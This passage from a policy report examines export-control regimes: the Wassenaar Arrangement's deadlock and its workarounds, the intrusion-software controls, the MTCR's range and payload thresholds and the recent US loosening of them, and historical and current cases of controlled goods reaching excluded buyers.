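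Some officials and analysts have proposed a "Wassenaar minus one", the same group without Russia. The Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia would have to consent to creating one. William Reinsch, a former American export-control official, argued in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that other members would probably oppose expulsion too, so the group would lose three or four members instead of one. He preferred "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the countries that make it.

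### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

In 2024 many governments stopped waiting for consensus and put the blocked items on their own control lists. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, France controlled quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, followed by the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. Each country wrote its own legal text, but much of the technical content was similar because members had already discussed the proposals at Wassenaar.

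The United States turned these parallel steps into a system. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect on 6 September 2024, introduced controls on quantum items, chipmaking equipment, technology for an advanced transistor design, and machines that print metal parts. BIS put most of the new entries in a "900 series" to distinguish them from entries agreed within a regime. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but a new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), lifts that requirement for exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item.

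A Colorado company that makes cooling systems for quantum computers would first look up the item in BIS's table of eligible countries. If Finland has a matching control on that item, the company can ship there under the exception. If the buyer is in a Group A:1 country with no matching control, the company must apply for a licence, and BIS presumes that it will approve. BIS decides case by case on applications for Brazil, which is outside Wassenaar, partly by considering whether the sale could add to the military potential of a country of concern. BIS presumes that it will deny applications for China or Russia.

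Like the AUKUS exemption, the exception requires a government to adopt comparable controls in its own law. But it grants access item by item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers without qualifying for chipmaking tools. CSIS counted 24 technologies under the exception and eleven partner countries that had introduced or announced similar controls (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia). On 17 September 2024, BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the table for some items.

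BIS was more lenient about people than about goods. It issued a general licence that lets American laboratories share controlled quantum technology with nationals of China and other countries of concern, provided they report on it every year. It also asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the licence.

All European Union members must control the items in Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, but the European Commission can amend that list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or under treaties. Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore also held up updates to the EU list. Meanwhile, more member states adopted their own lists. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven member states with lists that may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Goods move freely inside the EU,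 so a trader could buy a machine in a country that controls it and export it from one that does not.

In 2024 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, invited the Commission to study whether its existing powers could solve the problem. On 23 May 2025 all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission used that declaration as the legal basis for its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), whose explanatory memorandum describes the commitments as not yet on the Arrangement's own list. This stretches the idea of a regime commitment, since the Arrangement had not agreed to them and Cyprus, an EU member, does not belong to it. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council stopped the measure, which took effect on 15 November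 2025. The United Kingdom introduced similar entries a month later.

The EU has since done this again. Its 2026 update covers more chipmaking equipment and more types of integrated circuit, and is in force from 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combines decisions taken by the regimes in 2025 with another set of commitments from the member states. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission asks to keep the power to make such changes for five more years.

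### What members gain and lose

The main gain is speed, since a new technology can take up to three years to reach the Wassenaar list, whereas a single government can act within months. The EU as a whole was slower, adopting common quantum controls about 21 months after France introduced its own. The group is also easier to manage because no member is trying to arm Russia.

Exporters no longer have one list to check. The EU's update narrowed the differences among its own members but did not remove them. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission was still publishing a compilation of separate national lists in July 2026. Member states can use the compilation to require licences for items on another member's list, which closes some gaps but gives companies more rules to follow.

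Countries outside the group lose political influence. India, Turkey, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina belong to Wassenaar, where each can object to an entry before promising to apply it, but none was among the eleven partners that CSIS counted. They could comment when the proposals came up in Vienna, but they could not stop other governments from adopting them, and they must now match the resulting controls if they want the American exception. States outside Wassenaar have even less say. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) describes the consensus regimes as transparent and inclusive, but poorly suited to dealing with China's use of civilian technology for its armed forces. The American framework deals with China directly, through the presumption of denial. In that respect it resembles CoCom, though without a veto over what allies sell. CSIS reports that European governments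 are wary of any new regime that would openly target China.

The split need not be permanent. American law requires the government to try to get such items added to the relevant regime's list, so BIS's 900 series could in principle shrink as Wassenaar adds them. How well the controls work depends heavily on foreign availability, because a small group of countries has less effect on something that many countries can make.

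### The Arrangement at thirty

In 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year, its officials were still holding regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside it. In a speech to the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, György Molnár, who heads the Arrangement's secretariat, called the control lists "a public good" that any country may use (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). He has reason to praise the Arrangement's work, but the lists are widely followed. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan have adopted similar controls without being members.

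This also explains why few governments want to abolish Wassenaar. Many national laws depend on its lists, and SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes. The members' experts still do useful work on older technologies. Membership has stalled, and the 2025 plenary only reviewed "the progress of current membership applications". South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and an anniversary plenary was due in Vienna that December.

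### Intrusion software

The Arrangement's main test on software began in December 2013, well before the war in Ukraine, and had little to do with Russia's veto. That month, the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list: equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and tools connected with what they called intrusion software. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and Britain and France wanted to require licences for that trade.

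To count as intrusion software, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it would run someone else's instructions. Members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Controlling that would have turned anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone into an exporter.

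Security researchers objected that the definition described a technique that defenders use as well as attackers. To prove that a flaw in a phone is dangerous, a researcher often writes a small program, called an exploit, that gets past the phone's protections and makes it run outside code. The researcher then explains to the manufacturer how the exploit works. If the manufacturer is abroad, that explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. Researchers also worried about delay, because a company under attack needs help from foreign specialists within hours and cannot wait weeks for a licence.

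The version BIS proposed on 20 May 2015 was stricter than many had expected. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS promised favourable review for American subsidiaries in most countries, for commercial partners in Group A:5, and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It proposed a presumption of denial for products able to exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Under the deemed-export rule, a company might also have needed a licence before two of its own engineers could discuss an exploit in the same office.

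BIS received almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard's vulnerability researchers pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn, blaming the difficulty of getting licences in Wassenaar countries. BIS never put the proposal into force. In March 2016, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US government acknowledged that it would have to renegotiate the 2013 text.

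The EU had already applied the same text at the end of 2014, leaving licensing decisions to its members. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after leaked company files exposed its customers. The Wassenaar entry did not change in between. It required Hacking Team to apply for a licence, and Italian officials decided whether to grant one.

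In December 2017, four years after the original listing, the members agreed to amend the controls. They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control", which fits the systems a spyware operator uses to direct infected devices. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or to respond to a cyber incident. They also excluded certain tools that only deliver software updates. These changes addressed the most practical complaints, largely by making the controls depend on why someone shares the technology as well as what it can do.

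The United States took four more years to apply the revised controls. BIS published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, with a new licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception depends on the country, the kind of customer and the intended use. Suppose an American company sells a controlled tool for penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to break into its own network:

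- It can sell to a private company in Germany under the exception.
- It can also sell to a bank in Shanghai, because BIS gives favourable treatment to banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and American subsidiaries even in China.
- It generally needs a licence to sell to an ordinary software company in Shanghai, unless the export is for disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an incident.
- It needs a licence to sell to a ministry in Pakistan, because the exception excludes most government customers in Group D countries.
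- It cannot use the exception for Iran at all.

Even the German sale loses the exception if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on systems without their owners' permission. BIS first proposed requiring a licence for almost everyone, but ended with a rule that makes fairly fine distinctions between customers, because no one could tell a security tester from a spy by the tool's technical features. Rules for AI models face a similar difficulty.

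The exception is a clear improvement on the 2015 proposal, but it puts a heavy burden on the seller, who must find out whether a foreign customer counts as part of a government and how the customer intends to use the tool. An American rule can also do little about spyware from other countries. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, is outside Wassenaar and licenses such exports itself. The EU went further in 2021 with what SIPRI describes as a "catch-all control" on unlisted cybersurveillance products. It requires exporters to get a licence if the authorities warn them that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

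## The Missile Technology Control Regime: a rule about range and payload that became a rule about buyers

Wassenaar's members share a list of goods, and each government decides for itself who may buy them. The MTCR's founders agreed in advance to refuse almost all sales of the most dangerous missiles and drones, even to other members. Since 2020 the United States has instead based its decisions on who the buyer is for large drones, and partly for missiles, although the members have not agreed to any such change.

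### The 1987 design

In the 1970s American officials debated whether to treat missiles as conventional weapons, like the fighter aircraft that Washington sold to its friends, or like the nuclear warheads they might carry. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist, describes the debate in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. Missile tests by South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, and India's first successful space launch in 1980, strengthened the case for the second view. The Reagan administration adopted it in 1982, and the Group of Seven announced the MTCR in April 1987.

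In June 1983, a Pentagon working group chose the regime's two thresholds, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. It based the payload on an estimate by a specialist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region that officials expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread to. A missile based well behind the front line there needed a range of about 300 kilometres to hit useful targets on the other side.

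A complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres belongs to Category I, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports "regardless of their purpose". They may approve one only on rare occasions, when the buyer's government has made binding promises about its use and the exporting government takes responsibility for seeing that the buyer keeps them. The Guidelines bar any transfer of factories that make Category I items "until further notice".

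Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, as well as complete drones and missiles that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load. Members decide on these exports case by case, considering six factors, including the buyer's own missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the item. If they judge that a buyer intends to use a missile, listed or not, to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the strong presumption of denial applies again.

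Members also have a "no undercut" policy, so when one refuses a sale, the others refuse it too. In the example of the Egyptian coastguard's radar, such a policy would have stopped South Korea from making the sale that Norway had turned down.

The MTCR's written rules are the most item-based of the three regimes, since the presumption of denial applies to a French buyer as much as to a Libyan one, but allies had some advantages from the start. The founders left room for existing cooperation, so the United States could keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. The Guidelines also exclude crewed aircraft, even though a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon. And they restrict what members export, not what they build for themselves.

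### Trading payload for range

Whether a missile falls into Category I depends on its capability, not its advertised range, because an owner can trade payload for range by fitting a lighter warhead.

Suppose a manufacturer offers a missile with a 1,000-kilogram warhead and a range of 250 kilometres. Without the warhead it weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, and it holds 3,000 kilograms of propellant, which leaves the engine at 2,250 metres per second. The rocket equation gives the missile's speed when the propellant runs out:

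speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout) − losses

This estimate assumes that gravity and air resistance reduce the missile's speed by 500 metres per second. The missile then coasts like a thrown stone, and at the best angle its range is roughly the square of its speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

| | 1,000 kg warhead | 500 kg warhead |
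|---|---|---|
| Mass at launch | 5,000 kg | 4,500 kg |
| Mass at burnout | 2,000 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Speed at burnout | 1,562 m/s | 1,972 m/s |
| Range | 249 km | 396 km |

The missile flies almost 400 kilometres with half the warhead, so it belongs in Category I even though the manufacturer advertises a range of only 250. This calculation ignores the distance the missile covers while its engine is burning, but a more careful one would give the same answer. A missile can also trade range for payload, so one sold with a 400-kilogram warhead and a range of 450 kilometres is in Category I if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. With a drone, the owner trades payload against fuel.

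An official can apply the range and payload test without knowing who the buyer is, which makes the rule hard to relax for a favoured customer. But the test gives the same result for a cruise missile and a slow surveillance drone with the same range and payload, even though the drone would be poorly suited to delivering a nuclear weapon.

### How Washington brought the buyer in

In March 2018 American officials proposed that all MTCR members treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and they argued for the change at five technical meetings and two plenaries. Like Wassenaar, the MTCR works by consensus, and some members would not agree. The first Trump administration then made the change alone on 24 July 2020. The change covered the Reaper, an armed drone made by General Atomics, and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone.

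The administration said it was still following the Guidelines. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, made the legal case in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that a presumption nobody can overcome is a ban, and that the Guidelines leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. He was right about the text, but the Guidelines also allow Category I exports only on rare occasions, and reading that to cover a whole class of aircraft in advance is a stretch.

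Under the 2020 policy, officials would decide on these drones case by case instead of starting from a refusal. BIS wrote the change into its own licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy. Once a drone had passed the speed test, much depended on the buyer. Ford listed what would count in a country's favour, including strong export controls, a defence treaty with the United States and a good record with American weapons.

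President Biden went further in a memorandum of 3 January 2025, which covered missiles and space rockets as well as drones. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) describes "increased flexibility" in reviewing some Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The presumption of denial remained, but officials now had guidance on when a partner could overcome it. The United States had traditionally discouraged even allies inside the regime from building their own Category I systems, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

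The memorandum also narrowed the ban on factories to complete production facilities with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. The United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) points out that the Guidelines forbid more than this. The United States would generally still not support Category I military missiles in countries outside the regime, but it would consider helping selected partners among them with space rockets.

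On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. For drones, this reversed the Reagan administration's 1982 choice. The department still considers proliferation, but as one factor in its general policy on arms sales. Stone and Catchpole (2025) reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the change would allow a Saudi request for more than 100 Reaper drones to go ahead. The change did not help every friendly country. Kuramitsu (2025) noted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that Washington had kept large drones from Ukraine for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands.

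All three changes were American policy, and none altered the MTCR's Guidelines. In February 2026 President Trump ordered that arms transfers also help to build production capacity and support reindustrialisation at home, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026).

### Civil drones and named country groups

BIS used its country groups when it eased the rules for civil drones on 20 January 2026. Exporters had needed a licence to send many of these drones anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) let exporters ship drones with an endurance of 30 minutes to an hour to Country Group A:1 without a licence. BIS explained that such drones were widely available from foreign suppliers.

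The same rule opened licence exception STA to some previously ineligible drones on the missile-technology list. Exporters can now use the exception to send long-range cargo drones and large crop-sprayers to countries in Group A:5, provided the aircraft cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The 1987 threshold therefore still limits the exception, but below it, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer's country.

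Suppose a company in Kansas makes a crop-spraying drone with a 40-litre tank. BIS controls spraying drones with tanks of more than 20 litres as missile technology, because they could spread chemical or biological agents. The company can ship to an estate in India once the buyer has signed the STA statement, but it needs a licence to ship to one in Brazil. Brazil has belonged to the MTCR since the 1990s, far longer than India, but it is not in A:5.

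BIS expected the January rule to save only about 30 licence applications a year. In August it went much further. According to Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026), drones with an endurance of less than three hours are now controlled for anti-terrorism reasons only. For drones that fly for less than an hour, A:1's January advantage thus lasted less than seven months before most other countries got much the same treatment. Controls on military users remain, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) notes. BIS also tightened controls on exports to some sanctioned and embargoed countries, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). In American policy, the buyer therefore now matters more for large military drones and less for small civil ones.

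### The case for selling

Supporters of the changes argue that American restraint no longer kept drones from anyone. Former Pentagon officials Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley write in the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* that many Middle Eastern partners turned to China and other suppliers after repeated American rejections. Some went on to work with Beijing on manufacturing. Ford argued similarly in 2020 that the regime was giving the market to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. Buyers of American drones must accept limits on their use and may have to admit inspectors. Karako argues that China attaches no comparable conditions.

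The rule also left allies short of weapons. Karako says it delayed foreign sales of Arrow 3, an Israeli ballistic missile interceptor, for years because someone could in principle turn the interceptor's booster into an offensive missile. Germany is now buying Arrow 3. South Korea turned to Russia for space-launch technology that the United States would not share. Even the AUKUS exemption leaves out most missile technology.

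Two former National Security Council officials, Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, take the argument further in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They think that giving some allies missiles now makes the spread of nuclear weapons less likely, the reverse of what the regime's founders assumed. South Korea has a nuclear-armed neighbour and doubts about American protection, so it has more reason to want a bomb if it cannot deter an attack with conventional missiles. Karako agrees, and would replace the presumption of denial for close allies with a presumption of approval.

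This is the best argument for a rule about buyers, because it doesn't depend on what China sells. But it is hard to test, since nobody can observe how many American missiles would keep an ally from building nuclear weapons. It also supports sales to South Korea or Japan much better than sales to Saudi Arabia.

### The case for leaving the rule alone

Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that the United States made the 2020 change against the explicit requests of its closest allies. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Shephard that there was "great and widespread opposition" among them. These allies were well placed to buy American drones themselves, so they were not objecting because they had been left out.

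Critics feared that other governments would do the same. Stohl said that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints" (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Senator Bob Menendez objected that the decision would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. The regime has no enforcement beyond its members' own laws, so it depends on each government giving up sales because it believes the others will too.

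In a 2018 speech, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned that an exception for drones could justify a later one for missiles with conventional warheads (summarised in Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, 2025). Seven years later, the Biden memorandum covered missiles as well. Van Diepen then argued that it would be harder to stop other countries from using the same "national discretion" to arm their own friends, according to *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (Flatoff, 2025).

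He was especially worried about space rockets. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead, and Western governments had opposed the space programmes of Iran and North Korea by arguing that the two are interchangeable. That position is harder to defend if Washington helps its partners build space rockets while opposing their military missiles. Vaddi and Craft reply that India, Japan and Australia already had space programmes in 1987 and now work closely with the United States. That may justify trusting those three countries, but it gives the Iranian government no reason to accept the distinction.

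It is too early to say whether Van Diepen's prediction about other exporters is right. Restraint was already incomplete before 2020. China agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines without being a member, yet press reports and outside experts have named it as an exporter of Category I drones. In August 2026, China imposed strict case-by-case review on exports of listed drones and parts to a single country, the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (2026). China's commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. Nothing links this rule to the American reinterpretations, but it shows that China can also treat buyers differently by country and give similar reasons.

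Critics of the changes have the stronger case on missiles. Even Karako says the presumption of denial "did tremendous good" in its early decades, when it helped stop or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. He thinks the conditions that made this possible have gone, because Iran and North Korea are now suppliers themselves. But a cruise missile that can carry 500 kilograms is still much harder to obtain than a drone.

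### Who bought drones from whom

The claim that American refusals created customers for China and Turkey rests on a small number of cases.

| Buyer | American decisions on large drones | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Supplied Category I drones | |
| Saudi Arabia | Refused before 2020; considering more than 100 Reapers in 2025 | China |
| United Arab Emirates | Refused before 2020; more open to a sale from 2025 | China |
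| Egypt, Iraq, Jordan | Dent and Rumley describe repeated refusals in the region, but not country by country | China |
| Qatar | Approved eight MQ-9Bs, a version of the Reaper, in March 2025 | |
| Ukraine | Had withheld large drones as of September 2025 | Turkey |

The Saudi and Emirati cases fit the claim best, since Washington refused to sell drones to both countries and both have bought Chinese ones. The cases are evidence of foreign availability, but not that the refusals caused the purchases. Chinese drones came with fewer conditions, so a government that disliked American inspections might have bought them anyway. Separating these explanations would require comparing refused countries with similar countries that Washington had approved, which is hard because governments seldom publish their refusals.

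Saudi Arabia already had Chinese drones when it asked for more than 100 American Reapers, which suggests that it did not see the two as equivalent. American policy failed to keep armed drones out of Saudi Arabia, but it probably denied the country a better model for several years.

Turkey fits the argument less well. Karako says Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions on American drones. But Turkey is also a member of the MTCR, and the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of the same size. In 2020, Stohl predicted that the new policy would win few sales because the market was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I. Price, or other American rules on arms sales, may explain Turkey's success better.

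*Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports SIPRI figures showing that the United States and Iran account for 86% of recent military drone exports. Most of the American drones went to Ukraine and most of the Iranian ones to Russia. These global totals mainly reflect one war, so they too provide little evidence about whether Washington could win back buyers in the Gulf. They do show that Russia, an MTCR member, got drones from Iran, which is not a member.

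A before-and-after comparison of American licences would be more informative. The United States Studies Centre sees an effect in approvals of armed drones for India and of Tomahawk cruise missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. But it recommends that American officials start collecting data on approval rates, market share and diversion to judge whether the changes work.

### What membership is worth

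The founders did not give members an automatic right to buy Category I items. Members get information about missile programmes and a say in the rules. They also gain standing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that this may have influenced India's decision to join in 2016, since membership helped to legitimise the long-range missiles it already had. In March 2023 the United States also stopped applying the presumption of denial to exports of satellites and their components to member states.

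South Korea shows how little a country could gain from joining the MTCR. In 1979 it accepted American limits on its own missiles of 180 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload. Washington later agreed to raise the range limit to 300 kilometres, the MTCR's threshold, and then to 800 in 2012, before the two governments ended the limits in 2021. South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, so for two decades it was a member whose own missiles were subject to limits that the Guidelines do not impose. The limits ended mainly because North Korea's missiles made them hard to justify.

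India has done better. Its 1980 space launch helped lead to the MTCR, and 45 years later American officials were rewriting US policy partly for its benefit. In December 2024 a White House official said the coming memorandum was meant to advance commercial space cooperation with close partners like India, according to Deccan Herald's *US to update its MTCR export control policies for India* (2024). Membership in the regime probably helped India, as did its value to Washington as a counterweight to China, but the two effects are hard to separate.

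The recent changes weaken the incentive to join the regime. Qatar has approval for American drones without being a member, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the Emirates had to join before Washington reconsidered them. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, argue against requiring membership, because that would shut out Israel and Taiwan and because a hostile member can block a friendly applicant. Vaddi and Craft expect the prospect of better treatment to become the new incentive, leading countries to tighten their own export controls.

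That could work, as it did with Australia and Britain, but Congress had told those two governments what they had to do. The Biden administration did not publish the list of partners covered by its memorandum, or say what another country would have to change to qualify. Wilson and Swope asked the Trump administration to do both. Without that information, a government considering tighter export laws cannot tell what it would get in return.

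## How controlled goods reach excluded buyers

When a government loosens export controls on a country, goods can pass through that country to others that still face tighter controls. A firm in an allied country may sell to the enemy, or a front company in a permitted country may buy on the enemy's behalf. A friendly government may pass technology on, or it may fall and leave its weapons to a hostile successor. A controlled component may also reach an excluded buyer inside a larger product. All of these have happened, and a safeguard that works against one often has no effect on another.

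### An ally's firm: Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviet Union learned this from a spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker, and sought machines that could cut quieter blades. CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, barred its members from selling the Soviet bloc any milling machine with more than two axes of movement.

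*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office in 1980. The firm brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The next year Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to guide them and software for designing propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes.

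The companies openly gave Leningrad as the destination, but they falsely told their governments that the machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant. Officials in Tokyo did not notice that Toshiba shipped a different model from the one on the permit, and at least some of the machines ended up in a naval shipyard. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million, and disguised them as drilling machines. Unless someone inspects the goods, a technical threshold works only if the exporter describes them accurately.

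Western intelligence seems not to have noticed the sales until 1985. In one account, the trading firm's Moscow manager wrote to CoCom after failing to get paid for his silence, but Pentagon officials say they pieced the story together from other clues. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

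The military damage is much less certain. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. Toshiba was also far from the only supplier. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. If those machines were good enough to make propellers, CoCom's controls were much less effective than Toshiba's critics thought, and Toshiba's own sale did less harm.

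### A friendly government: Phalcon and Harpy

In 1996 Israel agreed to fit its Phalcon radar to four Russian-built aircraft for China. Phalcon gives early warning of aircraft and tracks targets in the air and on the surface. The Arms Control Association (1999) put the price at $250 million per aircraft. American officials feared that the radar would shift the military balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China, and in 1999 they publicly demanded that Israel cancel the sale.

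American export law gave the United States little basis for blocking Israel's sale of the Phalcon airborne radar system to China. According to *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013), Phalcon contained no protected American technology, so Israel did not need American consent to sell it. Strictly speaking, the sale was not diversion, because the government entitled to approve it had done so. The United States hinted that it might cut Israel's military aid, and Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000. Flight International reports that Israel paid China $350 million in compensation. In 2004 Israel sold the same system to India on three aircraft for $1.1 billion, this time with American approval, according to the Arms Control Association.

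The next dispute was over Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars. Israel had sold some to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China began sending them back for what Israel called maintenance and American officials called an upgrade. According to Flight International, the drones were to get a datalink that would let ground troops assign them targets. The United States demanded that Israel keep the drones and suspend defence technology ties with China. It also wanted Israel to get American approval for any defence or dual-use export to China.

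Israel gave in to US pressure and then rewrote its export control system. Until 2006 the office that licensed its arms exports also promoted them. A new office took over the licensing, and a 2007 law brought in the limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the MTCR. The pressure worked because Israel depended heavily on the United States, but the pressure came late. By 2000 Israel and China had already made more than sixty defence deals, worth $1 billion to $2 billion in Evron's conservative estimate.

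### A recipient that changes sides: Iran

The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran between 1976 and 1978, when the Shah was a close ally. After the 1979 revolution, the new government acquired the fighters without smuggling because it inherited the air force that Washington had approved to receive them. Its pilots flew them against Iraq in the 1980s.

Evron points out that in such sales a supplier has most influence over a buyer that is isolated and short of legitimacy, but governments like that also tend to be unstable. End-user promises are of little help once the government that made them has gone. In Iran's case, the United States could still limit use of the aircraft by refusing to supply spare parts, and it did. Nearly thirty years later, in 2007, the Pentagon suspended sales of surplus F-14 parts for fear that Iran would get them.

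### Traders in third countries: Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and their partners banned exports of goods that Russia needs for weapons. They agreed on a list of 50 "common high priority" product types, including processors, ball bearings and machine tools. Direct sales fell sharply, and Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, estimates that the embargo cut the EU's exports of these goods to Russia by 93%.

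The simplest way around an export ban is to use a front company. A trader registered in a permitted country orders the goods, names itself as the end user and resells them. Trade statistics record countries rather than companies, so they can only hint at this. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) looked for countries whose imports of a product from the sanctioning states rose together with their exports of it to Russia. The pattern was clear in some cases, such as radio navigation equipment passing through Armenia. Armenia's exports of restricted goods to Russia grew more than elevenfold between 2021 and 2023, though from a small base.

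Hong Kong matters more for chips. Russia used to buy most of its highest-priority chips from the Netherlands, spending about $20 million a month in 2021 and $63 million that December, apparently to stockpile for the invasion. Hong Kong has since become the largest supplier, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute. But its sales barely match the old Dutch ones, and some of the chips are probably Western ones resold at a mark-up. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock also mention the dummy servers that smugglers have used to disguise American AI chips bound for China.

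Components also travel inside finished weapons. Ito cites work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones, like Russian ones, rely on foreign commercial parts bought through intermediaries. Iran exports drones to Russia, so a Western chip can reach Russia inside an Iranian drone without appearing in any customs record of electronics sales to Russia.

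Most of what Russia buys seems to reach it without diversion. Stockholm School of Economics' *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) attributes about 67% of Russia's high-priority imports to substitution (purchases from producers outside the countries with controls), up from 55% in 2023. Ito also finds only limited evidence of EU goods reaching Russia indirectly. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. Substitution is a problem of foreign availability, so better policing of traders would not stop it. The split between substitution and diversion is rough, however, because public trade data do not separate Chinese products from Western ones that pass through China.

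Researchers disagree about how much Russia has lost overall:

- KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) counted $8.77 billion of priority goods entering Russia in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before sanctions.
- Emlinger and Lefebvre found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost volumes for 73% of the high-priority products by 2023.
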